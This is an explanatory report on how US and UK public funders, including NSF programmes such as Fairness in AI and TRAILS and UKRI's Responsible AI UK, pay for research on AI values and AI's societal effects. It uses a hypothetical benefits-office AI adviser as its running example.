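# Government funding for research on what AI should value and how it affects society

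## What is this research, and why would a government pay for it?

Much government-funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) aims to make AI systems more capable or to put them to use in industry. Governments also fund research on what AI systems should aim at and whose interests they should serve, and on how AI affects people, work and institutions. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and sociologists do this research, often with computer scientists. There is a precedent in genomics, where US funders paid for studies of ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) alongside the science.

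Funders seldom separate these questions in their accounts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most of Britain's public research money, promises in its AI strategy to support "responsible and trustworthy AI". Under that heading it includes technical research on safety, explainability and bias, as well as "social measures" for deployment. This could cover both a proof about a learning algorithm and a study of job centres, so it is hard to tell from the label alone what research the money pays for.

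### Three kinds of research under one label

Normative research is about what AI systems should aim at, whose interests should count and who should decide. Societal-effects research covers how AI affects people and institutions, for example through changes to jobs, courts, schools and elections. Technical alignment research is the search for ways to make an AI system reliably pursue whatever aims people give it.

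In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished technical from normative work. The technical problem is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative problem is which values, if any, people ought to encode. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that without an answer to the normative problem, engineers would have a means but no end. Because people hold different moral views, Gabriel thought the central task was to find fair processes for choosing among values, not to identify the one true moral theory. On this view, normative research includes political theory and law as well as ethics.

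A benefits office that offers claimants an AI adviser would need all three kinds of research. In May 2026 the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses official guidance to answer questions. Benefits are among the topics in strongest demand, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), though the assistant "does not attempt to provide advice". The AI company Anthropic is helping to build another assistant that would give tailored advice, at first to jobseekers.

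Suppose an adviser of this kind tells each claimant what to apply for. The office wants few errors and a bill it can afford, while the claimant wants every payment the law allows. Should the adviser mention a benefit the claimant did not ask about? Should it alert the office when an answer looks like fraud? These are normative questions. Data can show where people disagree about them, but no amount of data about claimants will settle them.

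Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 987 Americans to choose between a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a claim and an AI program that takes one to six weeks less but wrongly rejects 5% to 30% more claims. People answering for themselves accepted, on average, 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. On a 100-point scale, claimants were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. In a British sample with roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, the gap was 5.7 points, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points even when they were paid for accurate guesses.

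These gaps are modest, and the preprint *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024) dates the two surveys to February and September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A third experiment, with 800 Americans, found a difference in the same direction, with claimants giving speed about half the weight that non-claimants gave it. Only a fifth of the representative American sample were claimants, so an office that tuned its adviser to average opinion would mostly be following the views of non-claimants. The survey does not settle the normative question of whether claimants' views should count for more because they bear the consequences of errors.

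Societal-effects research on the same adviser would ask whether more people claim what they are due, how long they wait, and how many the office wrongly turns away. Some of this work records what people expect. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), for example, found that applicants for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, hoped a chatbot would tell them which document to send and make caseworkers interpret the rules more consistently. Measured effects are better evidence, and *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, but only when the chatbots were accurate.

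Technical work addresses that proviso. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven language models on 240 simulated requests for a referral to social services. The best model for final referrals, Qwen3.7-Max, chose exactly the right services in 67.5% of cases. The models did worse at including all of a person's stated requirements in the search, where the best, GPT-5.4, scored 38.75%. If a requirement is left out, the person may be referred to a service they are not eligible for. Results are better on a narrower task. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% for an assistant confined to published guidance. Methods that make an adviser follow its instructions would work as well for an office that wants to discourage claims as for one that wants to encourage them.

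In practice, technical and normative questions overlap. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so an answer that covers half of a question often fails. This measurement rule is also a small decision about what the state owes the person asking. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, argues that separating technical from normative work is convenient for a single paper but obscures how each side shapes the other. It also found that researchers have favoured the technical side. Speakers at a Stanford meeting in November 2023 had no agreed definition of "alignment" (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Because the word doesn't show which side a project is on, grants have to be sorted by the question they address rather than by title.

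### The case for public money, and a doubt

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. A published argument about whom an AI benefits adviser should serve meets both conditions. Once one benefits office has paid for it, every other office can read it for free, so no office has much reason to commission it, and the claimants who might gain most are unable to commission it themselves.

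*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety research. The costs come upfront and much of the benefit goes to others, so the market probably supplies too little exploratory work, and public grants "remain essential". The reasoning seems to apply more strongly to research on normative questions. A company can keep a technical method to itself for a while, but an answer to a normative question does little good until people can read it and argue with it.

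Governments have a further reason to fund research on AI's societal effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many harms from AI are diffuse or delayed, or fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to pay for research that would reduce them. In the example, the vendor's customer is the office, and the harm falls on the person the office wrongly refuses, who is not a customer of either. Computing researchers argue more broadly in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) that markets alone are unlikely to back ideas that are hard to make money from. They are right about the incentive, though their own profession would receive the grants.

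The main reason for doubt is that companies have to answer some of these questions themselves before they can sell an AI system. A model in a benefits office, for example, has to choose how to act when the office and the claimant want different things. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it should lean towards the operator, here the office, unless that would mean harming users, deceiving them or withholding information in ways that damage their interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command for conflicting instructions, and acknowledges that there is often "no one morally correct answer" that everyone can agree on. Both companies publish their rules, so a government can get them for free. The UK government's GOV.UK Chat already runs on Anthropic's models.

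Theory also does not predict that firms will always spend too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which competition generally drives the firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its spending.

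So the argument for public money is stronger for questions that a company can leave unanswered and still build its product. For example, Anthropic allows operators to limit what its model helps with, but not to turn the model against users' basic interests. An instruction not to mention benefits that a claimant hasn't asked about could fall on either side of that line. A company can write a clearer rule, but it has no commercial reason to investigate whether a company is the right body to decide what a state tells its poorest citizens.

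### From the legislature to the researcher

Public research money usually passes through the same steps. A legislature votes a sum for a department or agency, which divides it among programmes. Programme staff publish a call (US agencies use the term "solicitation") inviting researchers to apply for money to study a stated subject. Researchers send proposals, experts review them, the agency makes awards, and the recipients report on what they did.

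At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reviewers judge each proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. According to NSF guidance, a programme officer then weighs the reviews and recommends whether to fund the proposal, and a division director generally gives final programmatic approval. Applicants receive anonymised reviews.

British research money goes through an extra step, from Parliament to the science department and then to UKRI. The current settlement gives UKRI £38.6 billion over the four years from April 2026. Of that, UKRI has assigned £14 billion to curiosity-driven research, £8 billion to national and societal priorities and £7 billion to growing companies, with the rest for shared needs such as infrastructure. A philosopher of AI can apply for curiosity-driven funding through an open competition that doesn't mention AI, so counting only the AI calls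 would miss some normative research.

### Four types of funder

| Type of funder | Example | Who chooses the projects | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research council | UKRI's councils; NSF | Council staff, guided by expert reviewers | Mostly universities |
| Agency led by programme directors | DARPA, the US defence research agency; ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | One director with a budget and a goal | Universities, companies and non-profits under contract or grant |
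| Government institute with its own staff | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's managers | Mainly employees, sometimes grant holders |
| Multinational programme | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | Officials, following scores from independent experts | Often consortia from several countries |

Each arrangement favours different work. A council will consider a proposal from any discipline, but an unusual one can fail because its reviewers disagree about what counts as good research. A programme director can back an odd idea quickly, but normative research depends on whether that person sees a use for it. An institute's staff can work directly with real systems. The AI Security Institute, for example, helped to check GOV.UK Chat before its release. Multinational programmes can pay for comparisons across countries, but they require a large consortium and a lot of administration.

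The types also overlap. In February 2026 the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, called competitive expert review the best way to award money, but in the same findings it wanted programme directors "empowered" in their decisions. According to a University of Utah notice, NSF had already changed its process in December 2025, departing from the usual three or more reviews per proposal and giving programme officers more flexibility so that it could commit its 2026 money faster.

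### The arm's-length principle

Under the arm's-length principle, ministers set broad budgets and researchers judge the proposals. In Britain this is called the Haldane principle, after a 1918 report. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it to mean that decisions on individual proposals should follow an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The minister "must have regard to" the principle when funding or directing UKRI's councils, which means considering it but not necessarily following it.

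The definition also covers less than many researchers assume. When the science secretary, Liz Kendall, reserved £8 billion of UKRI's budget for national priorities in November 2025, she rejected the charge of political interference, according to Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025). She argued that the principle had never meant research without strategic direction. On the wording of the Act she has a good case, since choosing a subject is different from choosing a proposal. The change in practice is large all the same. Richard Jones, an emeritus professor of innovation policy at Manchester, calls the new system "much more hands-on" and "state-led" in Times Higher Education's *Will UKRI's funding buckets shore up UK research's sandcastle?*

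In normative research, the principle makes it hard for a minister to prefer one philosopher's proposal to another's, but it doesn't stop the minister from leaving philosophy out of the priorities altogether.

### Five tests of whether public money fills a gap

Whether government funding fills a gap depends on its additionality, the extent to which it produces research that would not otherwise exist. A large budget does not prove additionality, because the same research might have gone ahead anyway. Nobody can observe additionality directly, but five tests provide evidence about it.

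The amount governments spend on this research is hard to establish. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That comparison is old and covers AI research of every kind. In Britain, UKRI's councils funded AI separately until April 2026, and its chief executive, Ian Chapman, said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that a like-for-like comparison with earlier years "is not really possible".

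The test of subject is whether public funders pay for what companies neglect or for more of what companies already do. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, corporate laboratories favour work done before a product's release, such as alignment and testing, and give less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. A government that spent its whole budget on technical alignment could therefore fail this test even if it spent enough.

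Long-term funding matters because some effects take years to appear, and a team that loses its grant after two years may never see them. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security argues that some important but difficult areas need large, long-term investments that usually only governments provide.

Outside researchers also need access to AI systems, because they cannot study how a company has built values into a model if the company keeps the relevant parts closed. At the Stanford meeting, the researcher Nathan Lambert gave the example of reward models, the components that score a system's answers during training, most of which are proprietary. If a grant pays salaries but does not provide access, researchers may be able to produce only commentary.

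The last test is whether the research is independent, especially from companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the profit motive conflicts with rigorous research on the harms of products already in use. Co-funding can bring that conflict into public research, because the public programme also takes money or computing resources from companies or philanthropists. Governments also have interests in what the research finds. For example, a ministry that commissions a study of its own benefits adviser may not want to hear that the adviser turns eligible people away.

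## What have US federal research agencies funded?

The military pays for some research on machine values, but the main civilian programmes have come from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF provides 87% of federal funding for basic research in computer science, according to a 2021 think-tank review, Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*.

The federal government was involved in research on the ethics of other sciences before it funded similar work on AI. According to Brookings, it began to shape bioethics research in the 1970s, after press reports on the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genomics followed in 1990. In 2018 NSF made 21 exploratory grants on AI's impact on society, and a year later it opened a larger programme on one ethical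 principle, fairness.

### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

NSF ran the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon. Three calls for proposals between 2019 and 2021 led to 34 awards. Brookings puts the total budget at $20 million.

In the first call, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, each costing $750,000 to $1.25 million over up to three years. By the last call, NSF (2021) had lowered the range to $600,000 to $1 million. US universities and research non-profits could apply. Suitable subjects included ways to explain an algorithm's decisions, statistical tests for bias, and proofs that certain definitions of fairness are incompatible.

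NSF expected the lead researcher on every project to have expertise in computer science, and projects had to show "computational innovation". A philosopher could join a team, but a purely philosophical study of what fairness requires would not have qualified.

NSF staff chose the projects with advice from outside reviewers. Amazon could not see the proposals or observe the review. It learned only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and the distribution of reviewers' ratings.

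Amazon had more rights after NSF chose the winning teams. Each team received an NSF grant and had a separate agreement with Amazon, which could require progress reports, calls and on-site reviews. Teams had to budget for two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon is based. They also had to give both funders a free licence to any inventions and release their code on terms that let a company build it into a closed-source product. NSF ruled out the usual "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.

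Other conditions protected the researchers. NSF told them to give Amazon only what they intended to share widely, and it did not share its project reports with the company. Amazon staff could advise a project only if the team consented, and the researchers did not have to follow the advice.

The split between NSF and Amazon is less clear. Brookings reports that each paid about $10 million, but figures for individual awards suggest that Amazon paid less. For example, a team that built free legal-information tools lists $375,000 from NSF and $225,000 from Amazon on its project page, *Using AI to Increase Fairness by Improving Access to Justice*.

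Amazon Science, Amazon's research website, announced a total of up to $9.5 million for 13 projects in the third round, but the sums it lists for each project add up to only about $6.3 million. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that NSF's award listings leave out Amazon's contribution, which likely explains the difference. If Amazon Science copied its figures from those listings, Amazon paid about a third of that round.

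### The dispute over Amazon's part

The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected in May 2019, while the first call was open, in a Nature commentary titled *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Benkler, 2019). He accepted that companies' input was essential, but complained that they had gained the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society and on how to judge those effects morally. He wanted publicly funded organisations to do this work, subject to peer review and open to scrutiny by civil society.

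Besides Amazon, Benkler cited Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and an ethics board that Google had set up and then abandoned, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). He thought public mistrust of technology companies gave governments leverage. He thought governments should use it to make the companies share data, in protected databases, with publicly funded researchers whom the companies could not influence.

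NSF answered, in an email that AIwire printed in full, that partnerships with industry give university researchers real-world problems to work on and speed the use of published results. It also said that Amazon would have no role in selecting proposals, that the results would be open, and that many other organisations stood to benefit from them. NSF added in a later article, *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, that companies have data, computing power and experienced staff, and that researchers who know more about how industry uses AI can draw better conclusions.

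The programme's rules support NSF's reply on selection. The reply is weaker on Benkler's main point, which was about who frames the research. NSF and Amazon chose the subject together before any researcher applied. The stated goal in the 2019 call was trustworthy AI systems "that are readily accepted and deployed", and NSF promised that the funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance" of AI. A researcher who suspected that some kinds of system should not be deployed at all would have found it awkward to apply. The arrangement also fell short of what Benkler wanted on data, since Amazon could offer software and computing infrastructure but did not have to.

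Brookings noticed the same wording and observed that large technology companies would benefit enormously from greater public trust in AI. It still found no reason to think that the partnership had compromised NSF's independence, and it preferred the partnership to companies funding academics directly. None of the grant holders it contacted had concerns about the selection process. However, grant holders have little reason to complain, and Brookings discloses that NSF and Amazon are among its donors.

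The awards are some evidence against the worst version of the charge, that Amazon steered the programme away from its own conduct. In the third round, NSF chose a Columbia University project on preventing discrimination in online auctions, pricing and marketing, all of which matter to Amazon's business. Amazon would probably have avoided that subject if it had been steering the programme, though the list of winners doesn't show which projects researchers never proposed.

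### What the fairness grants asked

One early project studied algorithms that advise judges on bail. Such an algorithm can meet one mathematical definition of fairness while failing another. Suppose an algorithm assesses 100 defendants from each of two racial groups, and half of each group would commit no offence if released. It makes 20 mistakes in each group, so it is 80% accurate for both. But in the first group, every mistake is a harmless defendant kept in jail. That is 20 of the 50 harmless defendants, a false-positive rate of 40%. In the second group, every mistake is the release of someone who would offend, so the false-positive rate is zero.

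The researchers asked members of the public which kind of equality mattered more. Brookings reports that respondents slightly preferred an algorithm with equal false-positive rates to one with equal accuracy. COMPAS, a well-known risk-scoring tool, was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but produced more false positives for Black defendants. The survey is useful evidence of public opinion, but it does not establish which definition of equality a court should use, and a slight preference would be a weak basis for choosing one.

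A team that included Min Kyung Lee at the University of Texas at Austin received a collaborative award of $581,013. *Advancing Fairness in AI with Human-Algorithm Collaborations*, from UT Austin's School of Information, describes a plan to develop ways for people with a stake in a decision to express what they consider fair, and to turn their answers into new measures of fairness towards individuals. Algorithms would then manage the trade-offs between these measures and existing ones. The team takes a position on a normative question, who should decide what counts as fair, and bases its technical work on that position.

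The award most clearly for normative research went to Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, who received $560,345 in the third round. They proposed to base algorithmic fairness on normative economics, which evaluates policies by asking what ought to be done, whereas most research on algorithmic fairness looks for equal statistics across demographic groups. They represent people's preferences as utility functions, which measure numerically how well an outcome suits a person, and judge a system by the welfare it produces.

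The two approaches can conflict. In their abstract, reproduced by Amazon Science, Chen and Procaccia warn that standard fairness rules may reduce the welfare of the groups they are meant to protect. The system they planned to study helps decide where refugees settle. A rule requiring equal employment rates for two groups of refugees, for instance, could be satisfied by sending the more successful group to places with fewer jobs, without helping the other group. The researchers asked whether normative economics could be reconciled with existing definitions of fairness, and what fairness in AI should be.

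Of the 13 abstracts in that round, theirs is the only one whose main question is what fairness means. Most of the others are technical, such as a project to make speech recognition work for people with regional accents or disabilities. A few are closer to research on how AI affects society. For example, researchers at Bowling Green State University planned to test whether young people in the juvenile justice system, and the officials who deal with them, understand risk scores better when a computer explains the scores.

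The programme ended with this round. Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" and that its general computer science directorate would absorb the work. Brookings warned that fairness research would lose its separate budget line and that nobody would report on the projects as a group. NSF now lists the programme as archived.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

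NSF next partnered with Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that sells no AI products, on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The agency planned to spend $20 million over the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years on about nine awards a year, with up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Good Ventures foundation was also a partner.

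These funders had more access to the review than Amazon had been given. They could observe it and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and NSF shared the annual and final project reports with them. NSF made the decisions, and the funders' employees could not take part in any proposal. The looser rule on observation is defensible because neither funder would be subject to standards that the research might support. But Open Philanthropy had strong views about which AI risks matter, and its money helped put one of those risks on a public agenda.

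The programme funded technical research. NSF wanted methods for detecting or preventing unsafe behaviour, including cases in which a system competently pursues an objective that nobody intended. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their chosen system and then provide mathematical or experimental evidence that the system met the definition. They did not have to examine whether the definition was the right one, or for whom.

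NSF announced the first 11 projects, totalling $10.9 million. Many concern robots, vehicles or other autonomous machines. A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes before the machine does something dangerous. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour. Only one summary, for a joint project of UCLA and the University of Illinois, mentions human values, and it lists alignment with them as one of several hoped-for benefits of better safety checks. NSF has since archived this call too.

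### TRAILS, an institute for AI in law and society

While Fairness in AI paid for separate projects, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a single centre with one award from NSF's competition for national AI research institutes. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. NSF shares the $20 million cost with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The award runs from June 2023 to May 2028, and NSF pays it in instalments. According to HigherGov, a database of federal awards, the sum committed had risen from $2.25 million at the start to $17.2 million by September 2025.

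At its launch, the institute aimed to shift AI from a practice driven mainly by technical innovation to one that attends to ethics, human rights and marginalised communities (NIST, 2023). Its research has four strands. In the first, on social values, researchers involve the people an AI system affects in its design, so that the system reflects their values. In the second, they develop algorithms and tools that make systems more transparent and robust. In the third, they measure how people perceive and understand AI, partly with methods from psychology. In the fourth, they study governance, and ethnographers observe the institute itself to see how technical choices become rules.

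The first strand comes close to normative research, but TRAILS starts by assuming that affected communities should help set a system's values, then works out how they can do so. It offers less guidance on what a designer should do when two communities want incompatible things, or when a community's preference would harm an outsider.

The institute also gives small grants to start new projects among its four universities. TRAILS (2025) announced seven of these in July 2025, worth just over $750,000 in total. In the fourth round, in 2026, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five teams, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. One team will use reports of AI failures to study how people's values shape their view of who is responsible, and which explanations restore trust. Another will follow local governments in Maryland and Washington as they try to put broad AI principles into daily practice. A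 third has a technical project, building lightweight AI to make drones safer.

TRAILS has no obvious successor. NSF announced $100 million with Capital One and Intel for a later round of AI institutes. The five new institutes cover mental health, materials, science education, human-AI collaboration and drug development.

### ReDDDoT and responsible design

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to invest in the responsible development of key technologies. NSF responded with the Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) programme. Its philanthropic partners were the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment. Applicants had to form teams with members from several sectors and examine the ethical, legal, community and social aspects of a technology as they developed it.

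NSF announced more than $18 million for 44 teams in the first round, which has 2024 award numbers. The round included 21 planning grants of up to $300,000, nine workshop grants of up to $75,000 and 14 larger awards of up to $1.5 million over three years. NSF counted each partner in a joint project separately. Judging by their titles, the 44 awards cover 37 projects, and the 14 larger awards cover eight of those.

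The $18 million is also an overestimate of spending on AI. The larger awards were also open to work on biotechnology and disaster prevention, and the planning grants include projects on human waste and phosphorus pollution. One of the larger projects, shared by four institutions, is developing ways for people to help protect the privacy of data used to train AI. Georgetown University received a planning grant for a framework to measure the impact of AI tools in government agencies. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, planned to work with groups of people who stutter on speech technology that serves them better.

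These are mostly studies of how to build or use a technology well, and they don't settle what its goals should be. When NSF announced the awards, it said it expected a second call for proposals but gave no date or budget.

### Doctoral training, social science and the humanities

NSF also pays to train researchers. NSF's *Advancing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Through the Power of Convergent Research* describes two doctoral programmes as they stood in about 2023. In one, at the University of Texas at Austin, 14 trainees from fields including robotics and urban planning were studying ethical AI, each with two faculty mentors. The university also created permanent graduate courses on AI and society. The programme defines ethical AI by a short list of values, including fairness, privacy and safety, and students mostly learn to apply them. One trainee had published three papers comparing cities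 designed by an AI image generator with cities designed by people.

The other programme, at Stony Brook University in New York, brings social scientists and data scientists together to study bias. One group of its students worked with experts from the Innocence Network, a coalition that helps wrongly convicted people, on an AI tool to find cases that a court might overturn. They tried to keep bias in the legal records from distorting the search.

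Philosophers and sociologists of technology have more often applied to NSF's social science directorate, SBE, whose programmes have included Science and Technology Studies and a separate one on ethical and responsible research. These programmes cover all of science, so proposals on AI ethics compete with proposals on topics such as laboratory misconduct. SBE accounted for $12.42 million of NSF's AI spending in fiscal 2024, or about 2% of the total, according to NSF's budget request for 2026. Even that sum covers all kinds of social and behavioural research involving AI.

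SBE also pays for economics, including work on how AI affects the labour market. The American Economic Association's *The Future of NSF Support for Economic Research* (2026) warns that the administration's 2027 budget request would close the directorate.

The National Endowment for the Humanities is in some ways a more natural funder than NSF for research on what AI should value, since it regularly funds philosophy, history and law and does not require applicants to propose computational innovations. It has supported humanities research on AI, including university centres on the subject. According to George Mason University, Congress gave it $207 million for fiscal 2026, after the president had asked for $38 million to shut it down. Its entire budget is less than a third of what NSF spends on AI.

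### How large are these sums?

| Programme | Money, including partners' share | Awards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | About $20 million, calls from 2019 to 2021 | 34 | Archived |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned for fiscal 2023 and 2024 | 11 in the first round | Archived |
| TRAILS | $20 million, June 2023 to May 2028 | One institute | Active, with seed grants for its own four universities |
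| ReDDDoT | Over $18 million in the first round | 44 | First round awarded; second call anticipated, with no date given |

NSF gives more than one figure for its total spending on AI. In August 2026, *Super Intelligence*, its web page on AI funding, put the total at over $700 million a year. (NSF now writes "super intelligence" on the page where it used to write "AI".) In its 2026 budget request, NSF counted $635.65 million for fiscal 2024 and asked for $655.23 million for 2026. It requested and received $868 million for 2021. That figure included many uses of AI in other sciences, and Brookings guessed that only $100 million to $150 million went to advances in AI itself.

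Brookings estimates that NSF spent about $3.3 million a year on Fairness in AI. That is 0.4% of the 2021 total, or 2% to 3% of the narrower estimate. The four programmes in the table total about $78 million over their lifetimes, roughly 11% of what NSF says it spends on AI in a single year. Without Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which is technical, the total is $58 million, and some of that went to technical work or to subjects other than AI. But the total excludes grants on AI and society from NSF's general competitions, which nobody reports separately.

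Those general competitions now matter more because two of the four programmes have closed and TRAILS makes its seed grants only to its own members. A computer scientist with a new idea about fairness can still apply to the directorate that absorbed the Amazon programme. A philosopher without a computing partner would look first to SBE or the humanities endowment, both of which the administration has proposed closing.

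## What do the UK's research councils fund?

British philosophers and lawyers can apply for public money to study AI without a computing partner. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) combines seven research councils, including the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), with an innovation agency and a funder of English universities. Besides its open competitions, it has two programmes on responsible AI. The larger, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), began with a funding call by the engineering council and three partner bodies. The smaller, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), runs through the AHRC.

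### Responsible AI UK

In late 2022 the four bodies offered one large award for a team to lead a national programme and give out grants. The University of Southampton won. UKRI therefore chose the programme's leaders, who have since chosen most of the projects.

Published accounts differ on how long the funding lasts. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes a four-year, £31 million programme, while King's College London, a partner university, gives five years in *Responsible AI UK*. The longer period fits the terms of the call better. The University of Cambridge's summary of those terms, *EPSRC* (2022), gives a grant period from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, one month short of five years. The four-year figure may come from the programme's largest projects, which could last up to 48 months according to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*.

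The £31 million figure may include about £6 million that UKRI does not pay. The call had a total budget of £31.2 million but offered an award of up to £25 million "at 80% full economic cost", which means UKRI pays 80% of a project's cost and the university covers the rest. £25 million is 80% of £31.25 million, which nearly matches the total budget. UKRI later committed another £4 million, and by January 2026 RAi UK described itself as a £35 million investment that had put over £17 million into projects.

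About £10.5 million of that went to three "keystone" projects, roughly £3.5 million each. UKRI announced that they covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. The three projects it went on to describe deal with policing and the courts, language models in medicine and law, and ways for ordinary people to audit AI, but none is about finance.

The policing project, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI tools that produce probabilities, at every stage from policing to probation. Facial recognition software, for example, may rate two images as a likely match, but the word "likely" may be lost as the result passes from the arresting officer to the prosecutor to the jury. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads the project. According to the programme's annual report, RAi UK (2025), the team has produced a checklist for police forces and a collection of mock-trial studies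 on how uncertain AI evidence affects legal proceedings. It has also given evidence to the Ministry of Justice, the College of Policing and a parliamentary committee on human rights.

In AdSoLve, the project on language models, Maria Liakata's team at Queen Mary University of London develops tests for models used in medicine and law. RAi UK reports that three NHS trusts tried the team's toolkit, and that "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic tools fell by 15% and clinicians' confidence in AI output rose by 20%.

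These results would be very important if confirmed, but the annual report does not define either measure or give the number of patients or clinicians. Identified bias could have fallen because the tools became fairer or because the assessors missed more of it, and greater confidence is an improvement only if it is warranted.

### From a question to a tool: the PHAWM project

Simone Stumpf at the University of Glasgow leads the third keystone project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), with 31 researchers at seven universities. Experts usually audit AI systems. Her team asked whether the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions could do it instead.

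This is partly a technical question about software and partly a normative question about who should decide what counts as harm. An expert auditing the AI benefits adviser might count only wrong answers. A claimant might also count a correct answer that left out a payment she was due. If a tool let her add such omissions to the audit, the office would have to fix them too.

The team chose two settings for predictive AI, health and media content, and two for generative AI, cultural heritage and collaborative writing. It then ran workshops to find out what amateur auditors would need. In health, 17 people, including patients, teachers and parents, attended three-hour sessions. They worked out what information they would want about a system and how to measure harm, and commented on mock-ups of the software. In cultural heritage, 96 professionals took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions,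 where they described how they work now and helped devise realistic audits.

Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", because they wanted an audit to record good outcomes as well as bad ones. The request is sensible, but it changes the purpose of an audit, which would otherwise be to find out whether anyone has been hurt. Good outcomes may then be weighed against bad ones, and somebody has to decide how many good outcomes make up for a bad one.

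By October 2025 the team had released a first version of its method and its "workbench" of tools, with open code, and had published papers at several computing conferences. It had 28 outside partners, including Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. The researchers are also studying whether such an audit could count as evidence that a company complies with AI regulation.

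The £3.5 million had paid for a method, working software and some knowledge of what non-experts want from an audit. The real test of Stumpf's idea would be an audit that found something experts had missed or led an organisation to change its system. The annual report, published about halfway through the project, does not describe one. The health workshops were also small, and patients who volunteer for a three-hour session on AI auditing are unlikely to be typical.

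### What else the programme pays for

RAi UK's other projects cover a wide range of work under the word "responsible", and some deal directly with whose views should count. Public Voices in AI, which received £750,000, reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers about how they use public opinion. Its leaders at the University of Sheffield worked with community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth, and set aside up to £195,000 for four projects with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. The team then wrote a guide for organisations that want to involve the public, with options ranging from giving participants little power to giving them a lot.

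Karen Yeung at the University of Birmingham worked on equality law. Her team brought European equality bodies into the committees that draft technical standards for AI, and secured draft provisions on fundamental rights in areas such as risk management. The project takes its values from existing law, so the team doesn't have to choose them and engineers have something definite to build. This approach helps less with questions the law doesn't address, which often include what an AI adviser should say without being asked.

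Other researchers try to measure values or check them for consistency. One team won a prize in 2025 for games that reveal players' ethical preferences. Another, at the University of York, built software to find faults in the social, legal and ethical rules that designers write for robots and other autonomous systems.

Another group of projects has little to do with AI's values or its social effects. RAi UK gave three Enterprise Fellowships to academics who wanted to start companies. One is developing a tool to predict dementia, another is analysing data from "black box" recorders in autonomous machines, and the third is automating the detection of damaged fruit on banana farms. RAi UK also funds a start-up accelerator. These may be good uses of public money, but they are counted in the same total as the study of asylum seekers.

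Some of the most visible results are in education. A team at the Open University produced eight free courses on AI and the law, which had more than 56,000 views. A project at the University of Edinburgh posted a handbook on AI literacy to every secondary school in Scotland.

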